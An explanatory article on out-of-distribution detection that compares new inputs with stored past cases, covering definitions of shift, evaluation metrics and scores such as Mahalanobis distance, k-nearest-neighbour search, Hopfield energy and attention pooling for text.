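# Out-of-distribution detection by comparison with stored past cases

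## What does it mean for an input to be unfamiliar, and how can stored cases reveal it?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection identifies inputs unlike those a machine learning system learned from. One long-standing method is to store past cases and measure how far each new input is from them.

*Memory-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Learning Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Statistical Guarantees* (Yang, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated car with an emergency braking system. A neural network uses images from the front camera to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a controller uses that estimate to decide when to brake. Every obstacle in the training footage was a car. When a bicycle appeared ahead, the estimate was wrong and the car hit it.

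The network was working normally. It takes in an image and outputs a distance, and none of its possible outputs means "unknown object". Classifiers have the same limitation. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories gives those categories probabilities that add up to one, whatever the photograph shows. Even when the input is strange, it often gives one category a high probability. In their survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) trace the whole field to the observation that deep networks classify such inputs with misplaced confidence. The warning therefore has to come from something other than the network's answer, and a store of past cases is a natural place to look.

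### Five steps

The methods differ a great deal in detail, but they share a skeleton.

1. Store past cases. The reference store may hold every past input, a selection of them, or only summaries such as averages. For the braking system it would hold frames of roads with cars ahead.
2. Represent them. Two photographs of the same street can differ in almost every pixel because a cloud has passed, so most methods do not compare raw images. They run each input through a neural network and keep its embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents the input.
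3. Compare the new input, or a batch of new inputs, with the store. The result is an unfamiliarity score, a single number that is higher when the input is less like the stored cases.
4. Apply a threshold. A score above it raises an alarm. To choose the threshold, engineers commonly look at the scores of a calibration set: familiar cases that they keep out of the store for this purpose.
5. Act on the alarm.

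When a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, the system usually ignores the network's output for that input. *Monitor and Recover* (Lin and Lee, 2025) calls this policy "detect and abstain" and argues that research should move from abstaining to recovering, because the system may still need an answer. A moving car, for example, still needs a distance estimate to control its brakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) lists other responses, such as calling a human, switching to a safe fallback, or collecting the unfamiliar input and updating the model. It adds that these responses shape the architecture of the whole system, so engineers can't just add a detector at the end.

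Checking new inputs against a memory of past ones predates deep learning. In the 1950s the neurophysiologist Evgeny Sokolov studied the orienting response, in which an animal turns towards a new sight or sound but stops doing so once the stimulus becomes routine. He proposed that the animal responds when a stimulus doesn't match its nervous system's model of past stimuli. Cold War radar engineers looked for unusual reflections that might indicate a new type of aircraft. In 1994 Christopher Bishop proposed estimating how densely the training inputs fill each part of a neural network's input space, and distrusting the network's output when a new input falls in a sparse part. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces current work to this tradition, called novelty detection, and to open-set recognition, the task of classifying known categories while rejecting unknown ones.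 The present name and most of the literature come from deep learning. In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel published a baseline that uses the network's own highest probability as the score. The term "OOD detection" dates from 2017, according to the survey by Yang and colleagues. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark, reported results for nearly 40 methods on one large image collection.

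### What counts as unfamiliar

An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the same probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels as the cases in the reference store. Otherwise, it is unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution.

Zhang and colleagues found no formal definition in earlier work and wrote one. They call a new distribution out-of-distribution if, for every fraction δ below one, some region of inputs and labels contains more than δ of the new distribution's probability and a vanishingly small amount of the old one's. In their example, the pair "car picture, label car" has probability zero in a collection of labelled animals. The definition is strict, because if one draw in a hundred from the new source could equally have come from the old one, the new source already fails it at δ = 0.995. Real sources, such as images of roads in clear weather and in light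 fog, overlap far more than that, so in practice unfamiliarity is a matter of degree.

Other definitions depend on the model's purpose. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, count an input as out-of-distribution when it falls outside the categories in the training data. The survey by Yang and colleagues also defines the task more loosely, as finding inputs to which the model "cannot or does not want to generalize". The words "does not want to" matter because a hospital, for example, may want a diagnostic model to reject every scan that departs from its training scans, even one it would probably read correctly.

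Whether an input is unfamiliar is a different question from whether the network gets it wrong. Hodge and colleagues illustrate the difference with a traffic-sign detector. A car for the European market should never meet a Chinese sign. It should be able to meet a rare European sign, but that sign may appear in so few training images that the network never learns it. A network can also fail to learn a sign just because of the training settings its engineers chose. Comparison with stored cases has a good chance of catching the Chinese sign and some chance of catching the rare one, but it will miss the last kind of failure if the store holds close matches for the sign. Finding errors on familiar inputs is a separate research problem, which Lu and colleagues list as misclassification detection.

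An input can be unfamiliar even if the network has seen many others like it. Many engineers now start from a large pre-trained model and adapt it to their task, so a network may have processed thousands of bicycle pictures before it saw any braking footage. *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) studies inputs that lie outside the task's categories but well inside the pre-training data. A bicycle still counts as unfamiliar to the braking system because the reference store contains only cars.

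### New things and new appearances

The bicycle is an example of semantic shift, in which a new kind of thing appears. In covariate shift, a known kind of thing looks different, such as a car at night when all the stored frames show daylight. If x is the input and y is its correct label, covariate shift changes the distribution of inputs p(x) but not p(y|x), the probability of each label for a given input. Hodge and colleagues list many causes, including a blurred camera, a camera mounting that works loose and vibrates, more fog than the designers allowed for, a software module that uses Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, and a car designed for American roads being imported into Britain.

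Authors agree less about how to define semantic shift formally. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024) defines it as a change in p(y|x) while p(x) stays fixed. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines it as a change in p(y), the mix of labels, and notes that p(x) then changes too. For example, when bicycles join the traffic, the inputs start to include pictures of bicycles.

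A method that compares inputs with stored inputs can detect only changes in the inputs themselves. It can flag the bicycle only because the bicycle looks unlike a car. If p(x) stays fixed and only the correct answers change, which Hodge and colleagues call concept shift, the comparison detects nothing, however large the store. For example, if a new law reclassifies electric scooters as motor vehicles, the correct label for a picture of a scooter changes, but the picture looks the same as before.

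People disagree about whether covariate shift should raise an alarm. Standard image benchmarks are designed on the assumption that it should not. As Zhang and colleagues put it, a blurry dog is still a dog, and a good classifier should label it as one. The hospital in the earlier example, however, would want an alarm. The unfamiliarity score does not settle the question, because it is a single number that can rise both for a bicycle in daylight and for a car at night.

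Unfamiliar inputs also differ in how far they lie from the familiar ones. CIFAR-10 is a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks. For this set, Zhang and colleagues treat photographs of other specific objects, such as bottles and apples, as near cases. They treat handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and landscapes as far cases, which are easier to detect. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet-1K, because almost anything resembles one of its thousand categories. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet-1K test sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors instead of by meaning. As a result, their benchmark counts the wildlife collection iNaturalist as far. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) counts it as near, and describes the grouping as based on similarity of meaning.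 Results on "near" cases are hard to interpret without a list of the test sets used.

### Distance and divergence

A stream of inputs can change as a whole even when no single input is odd. When this happens over time, it is called drift. Suppose half the stored frames show daylight and half show night, while nine-tenths of this week's frames show daylight. Every new frame has close matches in the store, so none warrants an alarm. But the mixture has changed, perhaps because the cars now run on a different schedule or because a camera has stopped working in the dark. Conversely, a single bicycle in a week of ordinary traffic hardly changes the weekly figures, but a car may still hit it.

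Comparing single inputs requires a distance. The best known is the Euclidean distance between two embeddings, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding numbers. The distance between (1, 2) and (4, 6) is 5 in either direction. The distance from a point to the whole store can then be its distance to the nearest stored point or to an average of the stored points.

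Batches call for a divergence, a measure of how different two probability distributions are. The best known is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For distributions p and q over the same set of categories it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The logarithm of the ratio of p to q is averaged over the categories, using p as the weights. The result is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

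Let p = (0.5, 0.5) be the stored mix of day and night, and q = (0.9, 0.1) this week's. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.9}+0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.1}\approx 0.51$$

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.37$$

The KL divergence between the same two distributions is 0.51 nats in one direction and 0.37 in the other, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense. The values differ because the two calculations use different weights. Night frames have become five times rarer, and that change has a weight of one half in the first line and one tenth in the second.

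The order can matter much more than this. Suppose the store contains only cars, and a tenth of this week's obstacles are bicycles. The divergence from store to week is ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, which looks small. The divergence from week to store is infinite, because the formula divides by the probability of a bicycle in the store, which is zero. An alarm for new categories should therefore put the new data first. However, an infinite score is awkward to use, and real camera frames don't come with known probabilities, so engineers have to estimate the divergence from samples.

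### False alarms, misses and a confusing abbreviation

A detector can fail by raising an alarm on a familiar input (a false alarm) or by raising none on an unfamiliar input (a miss). Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

Suppose four familiar inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four unfamiliar ones score 4, 5, 7 and 8. A threshold of 3.5 catches every unfamiliar input but raises one false alarm. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm but misses two unfamiliar inputs. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. In this example, the unfamiliar input scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and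 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold, it doesn't show how many alarms to expect once one is chosen.

Most papers therefore add a measure at a fixed threshold, usually FPR95 (also written FPR@95), the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper counts as positive. In most image papers, familiar inputs are positive, so FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that get through when the detector accepts 95% of familiar ones. This is the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. In other papers, such as the driving study by Yang and colleagues, unfamiliar inputs are positive, so FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that set off a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of unfamiliar ones.

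Two versions of one benchmark use the name FPR@95 for different measures. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats familiar inputs as positive, while its successor by Zhang and colleagues treats unfamiliar ones as positive. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) found the same split across the literature, along with papers that never state which convention they follow. Results under the two conventions can differ widely. For one detector that they simulated, with an AUROC of about 0.85, the false alarm rate at 5% misses was 46%, and the miss rate at 5% false alarms was 80%.

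## How is a single input compared with the stored cases?

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, and the stored embeddings average zero on both. Across the stored cases, the first number has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25, so their standard deviations (the square roots of the variances) are 2 and 0.5. A new input at (3, 0) is more unusual than one at (0, 2) by Euclidean distance, because it is 3 from the average and the other is 2. Measured in standard deviations, (0, 2) is much more unusual, because it is 4 standard deviations from the average and (3, 0) is only 1.5.

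The Mahalanobis distance, introduced in 1936, measures distance in standard deviations and requires only a summary of the stored cases. Other scores compare the new input with each stored case, which takes more memory but requires fewer assumptions about how familiar embeddings are spread out.

### Mahalanobis distance to class averages

Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, many of which rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance allows for this with a covariance matrix Σ, a table of how strongly each pair of numbers varies together. For a new embedding z and an average μ, the squared distance is

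$$d^2(z,\mu)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

In the example, this just divides the squared differences by 4 and 0.25, which gives 9/4 = 2.25 and 4/0.25 = 16, the squares of 1.5 and 4.

A single average is misleading when the stored cases form separate groups. Suppose each embedding is one number and the stored values are −5.5, −5, −4.5, 4.5, 5 and 5.5. A Gaussian (a bell curve) fitted to these values peaks at their average, 0. A new input at 0 therefore has a Mahalanobis distance of zero, the most familiar score possible, even though the nearest stored case is 4.5 away.

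Class labels fix this if the groups correspond to classes. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the standard version in 2018, and Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe how it works:

1. Run every stored input through the network and keep its embedding from the layer just before the final classification.
2. Average the embeddings of each class c to get a class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract from each embedding the mean of its class, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences.
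4. For a new input, compute the distance to every class mean and keep the smallest.

$$s_{\mathrm{Maha}}(z)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

With two classes centred on −5 and 5, the shared variance of the six numbers is 1/6. The input at 0 now has a squared distance of 25 ÷ (1/6) = 150, so it is about 12 standard deviations from either class.

The formula still makes the strong assumption that the embeddings of each class form a Gaussian cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape and orientation and can differ only in their centres.

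### Distance to the nearest stored cases

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested that assumption on the embeddings of a trained classifier. A standard statistical test rejected it for every class. They proposed a score that needs no assumption about shape, which most later papers call k-NN, for k nearest neighbours:

1. Compute the embedding of every training image and divide it by its own length, so that all stored embeddings have length 1.
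2. Do the same for the new input.
3. Compute the Euclidean distance from the new embedding to every stored one, and sort the distances.
4. Use the k-th smallest distance, r_k, as the unfamiliarity score.

If k were 1, a single unusual or mislabelled stored case could make a strange input look familiar. With a larger k, an input must be close to several stored cases to look familiar. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet, which has over a million. Averaging the k smallest distances worked about as well as using only the k-th smallest.

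The score can also be read as an estimate of how densely the stored cases fill the space around the new input. A ball of radius r_k around z contains k of the n stored embeddings, so the density there is roughly k/n divided by the volume of the ball. Embeddings of length 1 lie on the surface of a sphere. If each has D numbers, the volume on that surface grows as the power D − 1 of the radius, which gives

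$$\hat p(z)\approx\frac{k}{n\,c\,r_k(z)^{D-1}}$$

where c is a constant. A larger r_k means a lower density, so the two rank inputs identically. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k makes the same decisions as an ideal classifier that uses this estimate. The proof supposes that unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the regions where familiar ones are rare. Real ones seldom are. A bicycle on a road shares its background with every stored picture of a car on a road, and probably lands closer to them than a random point would.

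When embeddings were not scaled to unit length, the miss rate on ImageNet rose by 61 percentage points. This happened because familiar images tend to produce longer embeddings than unfamiliar ones, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point the same way. For example, a stored embedding might be at (6, 0), a familiar input at (10, 0) and an unfamiliar one at (3, 2). The familiar input is 4 away from the stored embedding, while the unfamiliar one is only 3.6 away. After scaling, the familiar input coincides with the stored embedding, and the unfamiliar one is 0.58 away.

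For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues used five other image collections as unfamiliar inputs. The average miss rate was 29.15% for k-NN and 37.94% for Mahalanobis distance. All miss rates in this section are at 5% false alarms. But Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five collections, including house numbers, where it missed 9% and k-NN missed 28%. Its average was worse because it missed 68% and 84% of two collections of scenes, where k-NN missed 19% and 48%.

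Both scores improved with contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of same-class images together and pushes those of different classes apart. The miss rate fell to 11.07% for k-NN and 16.52% for SSD+, which applies Mahalanobis distance to a network trained this way.

The gap was wider on ImageNet, where the unfamiliar inputs came from four collections of images of plants and animals, scenes and textures. On an ordinary network, k-NN missed 54.68% of these inputs, while Mahalanobis distance missed 87.43% and had an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than chance. With contrastive training, k-NN missed 38.47% and SSD+ missed 63.24%. Sun and colleagues attributed the difference to the number of classes, since a thousand classes are less likely than ten to form Gaussian clouds of the same shape.

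### Cosine similarity and Hopfield energy

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. For embeddings of length 1 it equals their dot product, the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and it is tied to Euclidean distance by

$$\|z-z_i\|^2=2-2\,z^\top z_i$$

The stored case with the highest cosine similarity is therefore also the nearest one, and scoring inputs by that similarity (with its sign reversed) ranks them exactly as k-NN does with k = 1.

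The comparison also works on parts of an image. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) describes a detector that cuts a few normal reference images into patches and stores an embedding of each patch. It then measures the distance from each patch of a new image to the nearest stored patch. The output is a map of these distances, so an engineer can see which part of the image triggered the alarm.

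Nearest Neighbor Guidance, which Park, Jung and Teoh published in 2023, combines similarity to the stored cases with the network's confidence. It takes the k stored embeddings most similar to the new one and averages their similarities, weighting each by the network's confidence on that stored case. It then multiplies this average by the network's confidence on the new input. The method treats an input as familiar only if the network is confident about it and it resembles cases on which the network was confident.

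Taking only the closest match throws away information about all the other stored cases. Hopfield energy keeps them. A Hopfield network is a mathematical model of associative memory that starts from a noisy pattern and moves step by step towards a stored pattern resembling it, lowering a quantity called energy as it goes. Ramsauer and colleagues published the modern version in 2021. For embeddings of length 1, and leaving out constants, its energy is

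$$E(z)=-\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp(\beta\,z^\top z_i)$$

The method computes the input's similarity to every stored case, multiplies each similarity by β, takes exponentials, adds them up, and takes the logarithm. The energy is low when the input resembles the stored cases, so it can serve directly as an unfamiliarity score. β controls how much the closest matches dominate. When β is very large, the best match contributes almost all of the sum, and −E equals the highest cosine similarity. When β is smaller, many moderate matches can outweigh one excellent match.

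Suppose the store holds 100 cases. Input A has a cosine similarity of 0.9 to one of them and 0 to the rest, while input B has a similarity of 0.8 to all of them. Ranked by highest similarity, A is more familiar. With β = 10, −E is 0.90 for A and 1.26 for B, so B is more familiar. With β = 100, the values are 0.90 and 0.85, so A is more familiar. Which ranking is right depends on whether A's single match is a genuine rare case or an error in the store.

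When similarity is written in terms of distance, each stored case contributes a term proportional to exp(−β‖z − z_i‖²/2) to the energy score. This term is a Gaussian bump centred on the stored case. The score adds up the bumps at the new input's position, so it is another estimate of density.

These scores require very different amounts of computing resources. The table compares their requirements for ImageNet's 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, with an embedding of 2,048 numbers per image.

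| Score | What the store holds | Work for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance to class means | 1,000 means and one matrix: 6 million numbers | 6 million multiplications |
| Distance to k-th nearest case | Every embedding: 2.6 billion numbers | 2.6 billion multiplications, then a search for the k-th smallest distance |
| Highest cosine similarity | Every embedding: 2.6 billion numbers | 2.6 billion multiplications, then a search for the maximum |
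| Hopfield energy | Every embedding: 2.6 billion numbers | 2.6 billion multiplications and 1.28 million exponentials |

At four bytes per number, that is about 25 megabytes for Mahalanobis distance and 10 gigabytes for the others. Speed depends as much on the software as on the arithmetic. The low multiplication count for Mahalanobis distance requires a program that transforms the new embedding once and then compares it with all the class means. A program that applies the matrix afresh for each class needs over 4 billion multiplications. Sun and colleagues, who used a library built for fast nearest-neighbour search, measured 36 milliseconds per image for Mahalanobis distance and 10 for k-NN. About 7 of those 10 milliseconds went on running the network itself. A later section covers ways to shrink the store.

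### Replacing the Gaussian with a family of shapes

It is possible to keep the small store of class means and still relax the Gaussian assumption. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConjNorm*, do so with Bregman divergences, a family of measures that includes several of those already described. Each member comes from a convex function φ, meaning one that curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. To compare z with a reference point μ, draw the flat surface that touches φ at μ and measure how far φ has risen above it at z:

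$$d_\varphi(z,\mu)=\varphi(z)-\varphi(\mu)-(z-\mu)^\top\nabla\varphi(\mu)$$

Here ∇φ(μ) is the slope of φ at μ. If z and μ are single numbers and φ(z) = z², the formula gives z² − μ² − 2μ(z − μ), which simplifies to (z − μ)², the squared Euclidean distance. The quadratic form φ(z) = zᵀΣ⁻¹z gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, and negative entropy gives the KL divergence.

The link to probability comes from a theorem about exponential families, a large class of distributions that includes the Gaussian and gamma distributions. Each member of the class corresponds to exactly one Bregman divergence, and its density can be written as

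$$p(z\mid c)=\exp\bigl(-d_\varphi(z,\mu_c)-g_\varphi(z)\bigr)$$

where the term g_φ does not depend on the class. Choosing a divergence therefore amounts to choosing the shape of the cloud around each class mean. Mahalanobis distance is the choice that fits Gaussian clouds. If the embeddings have another shape, a different φ will describe them better.

Searching over all convex functions would be impractical, so Peng and colleagues search over one adjustable number, p. They set φ(z) to half the square of the q-norm of z, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. The q-norm is a generalised length, calculated by raising the absolute value of each number in z to the power q, adding the results, and taking the q-th root. When p = 2, q is also 2, and the divergence is half the squared Euclidean distance. Other values of p change how much one large difference counts compared with many small ones.

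Once p is fixed, ConjNorm computes exp(−d_φ(z, μ_c)) for each class, divides by a constant that makes the class's total probability equal to one, and averages over the classes. A low average marks the input as unfamiliar. The constant is an integral over the whole embedding space and has no simple formula for most values of p, so Peng and colleagues estimate it by random sampling. Mahalanobis scoring omits this normalization. Peng and colleagues point out that a distance alone is not proportional to the density of the familiar data, even when each class's embeddings are Gaussian.

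They reported miss rates up to 13.25 points lower than the best earlier method's on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and up to 28.19 points lower on ImageNet. But each class still has only one centre, and the divergence grows in every direction away from it. If the pictures labelled "crane" include both birds and building machinery, the point halfway between them can again look typical, a problem that nearest-neighbour search does not have.

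### Scaling embeddings revives the Mahalanobis distance

The results of 2022 suggested that Gaussian clouds were a poor model for large collections of images. Müller and Hein found that much of the trouble had a simpler cause, the length of the embeddings. They began with two image classifiers of similar quality that gave very different results with Mahalanobis distance on NINCO, a collection of unfamiliar images that people had checked one by one to remove ImageNet categories. The miss rate was 58% with SwinV2-B, the more accurate classifier, and 31% with a vision transformer called ViT-B16-augreg.

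In a Gaussian cloud with about a thousand dimensions, nearly all points lie at almost the same distance from the origin. The embeddings from ViT-B16-augreg roughly matched this prediction, but the lengths of those from SwinV2-B varied widely, both within and between classes. Short embeddings received low unfamiliarity scores even when the images were unfamiliar, so the detector missed those images. This also explained why Mahalanobis detectors often accepted plain black or single-colour images as familiar, which cause little activity in a network and so yield short embeddings.

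Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every embedding by its length before computing the class means and the covariance matrix, and does the same to each new input's embedding. This lowered SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO from 58% to 31%. In 17 further tests with simple artificial images, a score failed if it missed at least a tenth of the images. The original score failed 10 of these tests, and Mahalanobis++ passed all 17.

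They repeated the comparison on 44 classifiers trained on ImageNet, with five collections of unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis++ lowered the average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%. Nearest Neighbor Guidance averaged 44.8% and k-NN 48.9%. k-NN did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 classifiers, including a ResNet-50 with contrastive training, the kind of network that gave Sun and colleagues their best ImageNet results. On that network, the original Mahalanobis distance had a miss rate of 95.5%, compared with 47.0% for k-NN and 44.5% for Mahalanobis++.

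So k-NN probably won in 2022 partly because it used scaled embeddings while plain Mahalanobis distance did not. Scaling can't be the whole explanation, because SSD+, which Müller and Hein list among the methods that already scale their embeddings, still lost clearly to k-NN on ImageNet. The two studies used different test images and different trained networks, so comparing their figures doesn't establish why k-NN won.

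Scaling worsened detection for three of the 44 classifiers. Two of them came from the same training recipe as ViT-B16-augreg, and their embeddings already had well-behaved lengths. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) therefore makes the amount of scaling adjustable, dividing each embedding by its length raised to a power β (a different quantity from the β in the Hopfield energy). An embedding of length 9 stays at 9 when β = 0, shrinks to 3 when β = 0.5, and shrinks to 1 when β = 1. The best β varied from model to model. The method chooses β from the geometry of the familiar embeddings alone, so engineers need no examples of unfamiliar inputs. The chosen β often worked better than both β = 0 and β = 1.

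In 2021, Jie Ren and colleagues designed another adjustment, relative Mahalanobis distance, for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble familiar ones. It fits one more Gaussian to all the stored embeddings, ignoring their classes, and subtracts the distance to that Gaussian from the distance to the nearest class. This lowers the score of an input that is far from everything for reasons unrelated to class, such as unusual lighting. This method can also use scaled embeddings.

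### Embeddings from large pretrained models

Engineers can also keep the same score and change the network that produces the embeddings. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, stored embeddings of the ImageNet training set from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled images. Without any further training of the network, plain nearest-neighbour search missed 29.27% of the unfamiliar images on the benchmark where Sun and colleagues had reported 38.47% with a network trained specially for the task. Training DINOv2 further on ImageNet made the results worse on three of the four test collections.

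Zhao and colleagues also reported a miss rate of only 8.9% on two harder collections, NINCO and ImageNet-O. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on that figure. It tested 21 detectors, including nearest-neighbour search, on a much larger version of DINOv2, also without further training. Even the best detector missed 29% of NINCO and 31% of ImageNet-O.

Their own benchmark is harder still. Some of ImageNet's validation images are mislabelled, and some show things that belong to none of the thousand categories. One picture labelled "electric ray" shows a Denison barb, an aquarium fish. Annotators found 655 such images and agreed on a correct label for each. These images look very much like familiar ones because people had once accepted them as members of ImageNet categories, and they share the same source and style of photography. The table gives miss rates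 for three classifiers: ResNet-50, an older and smaller network; EVA02-L, the most accurate of the eight they tested; and DINOv3-7B, the largest.

| Score | ResNet-50 | EVA02-L | DINOv3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 91.0% | 66.7% | 93.0% |
| Mahalanobis, scaled embeddings | 82.3% | 65.0% | 74.8% |
| Relative Mahalanobis, scaled embeddings | 80.2% | 65.0% | 64.4% |
| k-NN | 91.5% | 75.3% | 84.0% |
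| Cosine similarity to class means | 86.1% | 67.9% | 67.5% |
| Nearest Neighbor Guidance | 88.9% | 72.4% | 75.4% |

Scaling helps on all three, most of all on DINOv3-7B. Scaled Mahalanobis distance beats k-NN on all eight classifiers in the study, which agrees with Müller and Hein's finding. But the lowest miss rate that any of the 21 detectors achieved on any of the eight classifiers is 64.4%, whereas the best detector for EVA02-L missed only 17% on NINCO. Testing a detector only on NINCO would lead someone to badly overestimate how well it detects close look-alikes.

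In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) found that a single Gaussian often does well when the stored cases have no labels, although the example with clusters at −5 and 5 suggests it should do badly. They fitted one Gaussian to unlabelled embeddings from DINOv3 models of three sizes. With CIFAR-10 as familiar and CIFAR-100 as unfamiliar, the AUROC rose from 0.864 for the small model to 0.970 for the large one. With 200 ImageNet categories as familiar and NINCO as unfamiliar, it rose from 0.700 to 0.908.

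As the models grew, the familiar embeddings spread out and did not become more Gaussian. The unfamiliar ones moved even further out, beyond the familiar clusters rather than into the gaps between them. A single Gaussian is good enough for that arrangement, because an unfamiliar input in a gap, like the one at 0 in the one-number example, would be rare.

Barkley and colleagues ran the same tests with ReSCOPED, a more elaborate detector that trains a small neural network on the stored embeddings to estimate the slope and curvature of their density around each new input. With 200 ImageNet categories treated as familiar, ReSCOPED's average AUROC was higher than the simple detector's by 0.093 on the small DINOv3 model, but by only 0.005 on the large one, which produces better embeddings.

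However, no score performs best in every setting. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) tested whether measures of neural collapse in a trained classifier can predict which score will do best. Neural collapse is the tendency of a classifier's embeddings to bunch tightly around their class means as training goes on. Scores based on class means or on the boundaries between classes did better when the collapse was strong, while scores based on gradients or on the overall surface along which the embeddings lie did better when it was weak.

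They then trained a simple model to recommend a shortlist of scores from eight such measures. They trained it on classifiers of one design (VGG-13) and applied it to another (ResNet-18). The shortlists came 55–80% closer to the best available choice than the strongest single score applied everywhere. The method needs no unfamiliar examples from the new classifier, which is useful because engineers rarely have a realistic sample of what will go wrong.

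### Text: many embeddings for one input

An image classifier usually produces one embedding per image. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces an embedding for each. Stored texts are therefore sequences of embeddings that vary in length, but the scores above are computed on a single point. The usual solution is to average each text's token embeddings and apply Mahalanobis distance to the average.

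Averaging a text's tokens can erase the difference between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tokens per text and two numbers per token. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). No unfamiliar token resembles any familiar one, but every text averages to about (0, 0), so no distance computed from the averages can be used to tell the two kinds apart.

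To get round this, Hofmann and colleagues rewrite the Mahalanobis distance as a sum over directions. If z̄ is the average token embedding of the new text and μ is the average over the stored texts, then

$$d^2(\bar z,\mu)=\sum_{j}\bigl(w_j^\top\bar z-w_j^\top\mu\bigr)^2$$

where the vectors w_j come from the inverse covariance matrix. Each term measures how far the new text departs from the stored texts along one direction. AP-OOD keeps this sum but replaces the plain averages with weighted ones. For direction w, the weight of token embedding z_s is

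$$a_s=\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_s)}{\sum_t\exp(\beta\,w^\top z_t)}$$

so the tokens that point most strongly along w dominate. This is attention pooling, the "AP" in the name. The method also applies it to all the tokens in the stored texts to obtain the reference value. With β = 0 all tokens count equally, and the formula can reproduce the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.

In the two-token example, take w = (1, 1) and β = 1. The familiar tokens have dot products of 2 and −2 with w and receive weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so their weighted average along w is 1.93. The reference value from the stored texts is also 1.93, so the familiar text's squared distance from it is zero. Both unfamiliar tokens have a dot product of 0 with w, so their weighted average is 0 and the squared distance is 1.93², or about 3.7, which now makes the two kinds of text easy to separate.

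AP-OOD learns the directions from the familiar texts instead of taking them from a covariance matrix. It does this by making the average squared distance of those texts small. Setting every w_j to zero would achieve that trivially, so the training objective also favors longer vectors, through the logarithm of their squared length. If a few examples of unfamiliar text are available, training can also increase their distances.

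Hofmann and colleagues tested AP-OOD on PEGASUS, a language model trained to summarise BBC news articles. Such models can fail on unfamiliar text. Earlier researchers found that one trained on BBC articles often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". The unfamiliar texts in the test were two collections of news from other publishers, posts from Reddit, and chat conversations. Using the embeddings of the input text, AP-OOD missed an average of 4.67% of them. Mahalanobis distance on averaged embeddings missed 39.69% and k-NN 60.56%. The strongest competitor, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point, missed 27.84%.

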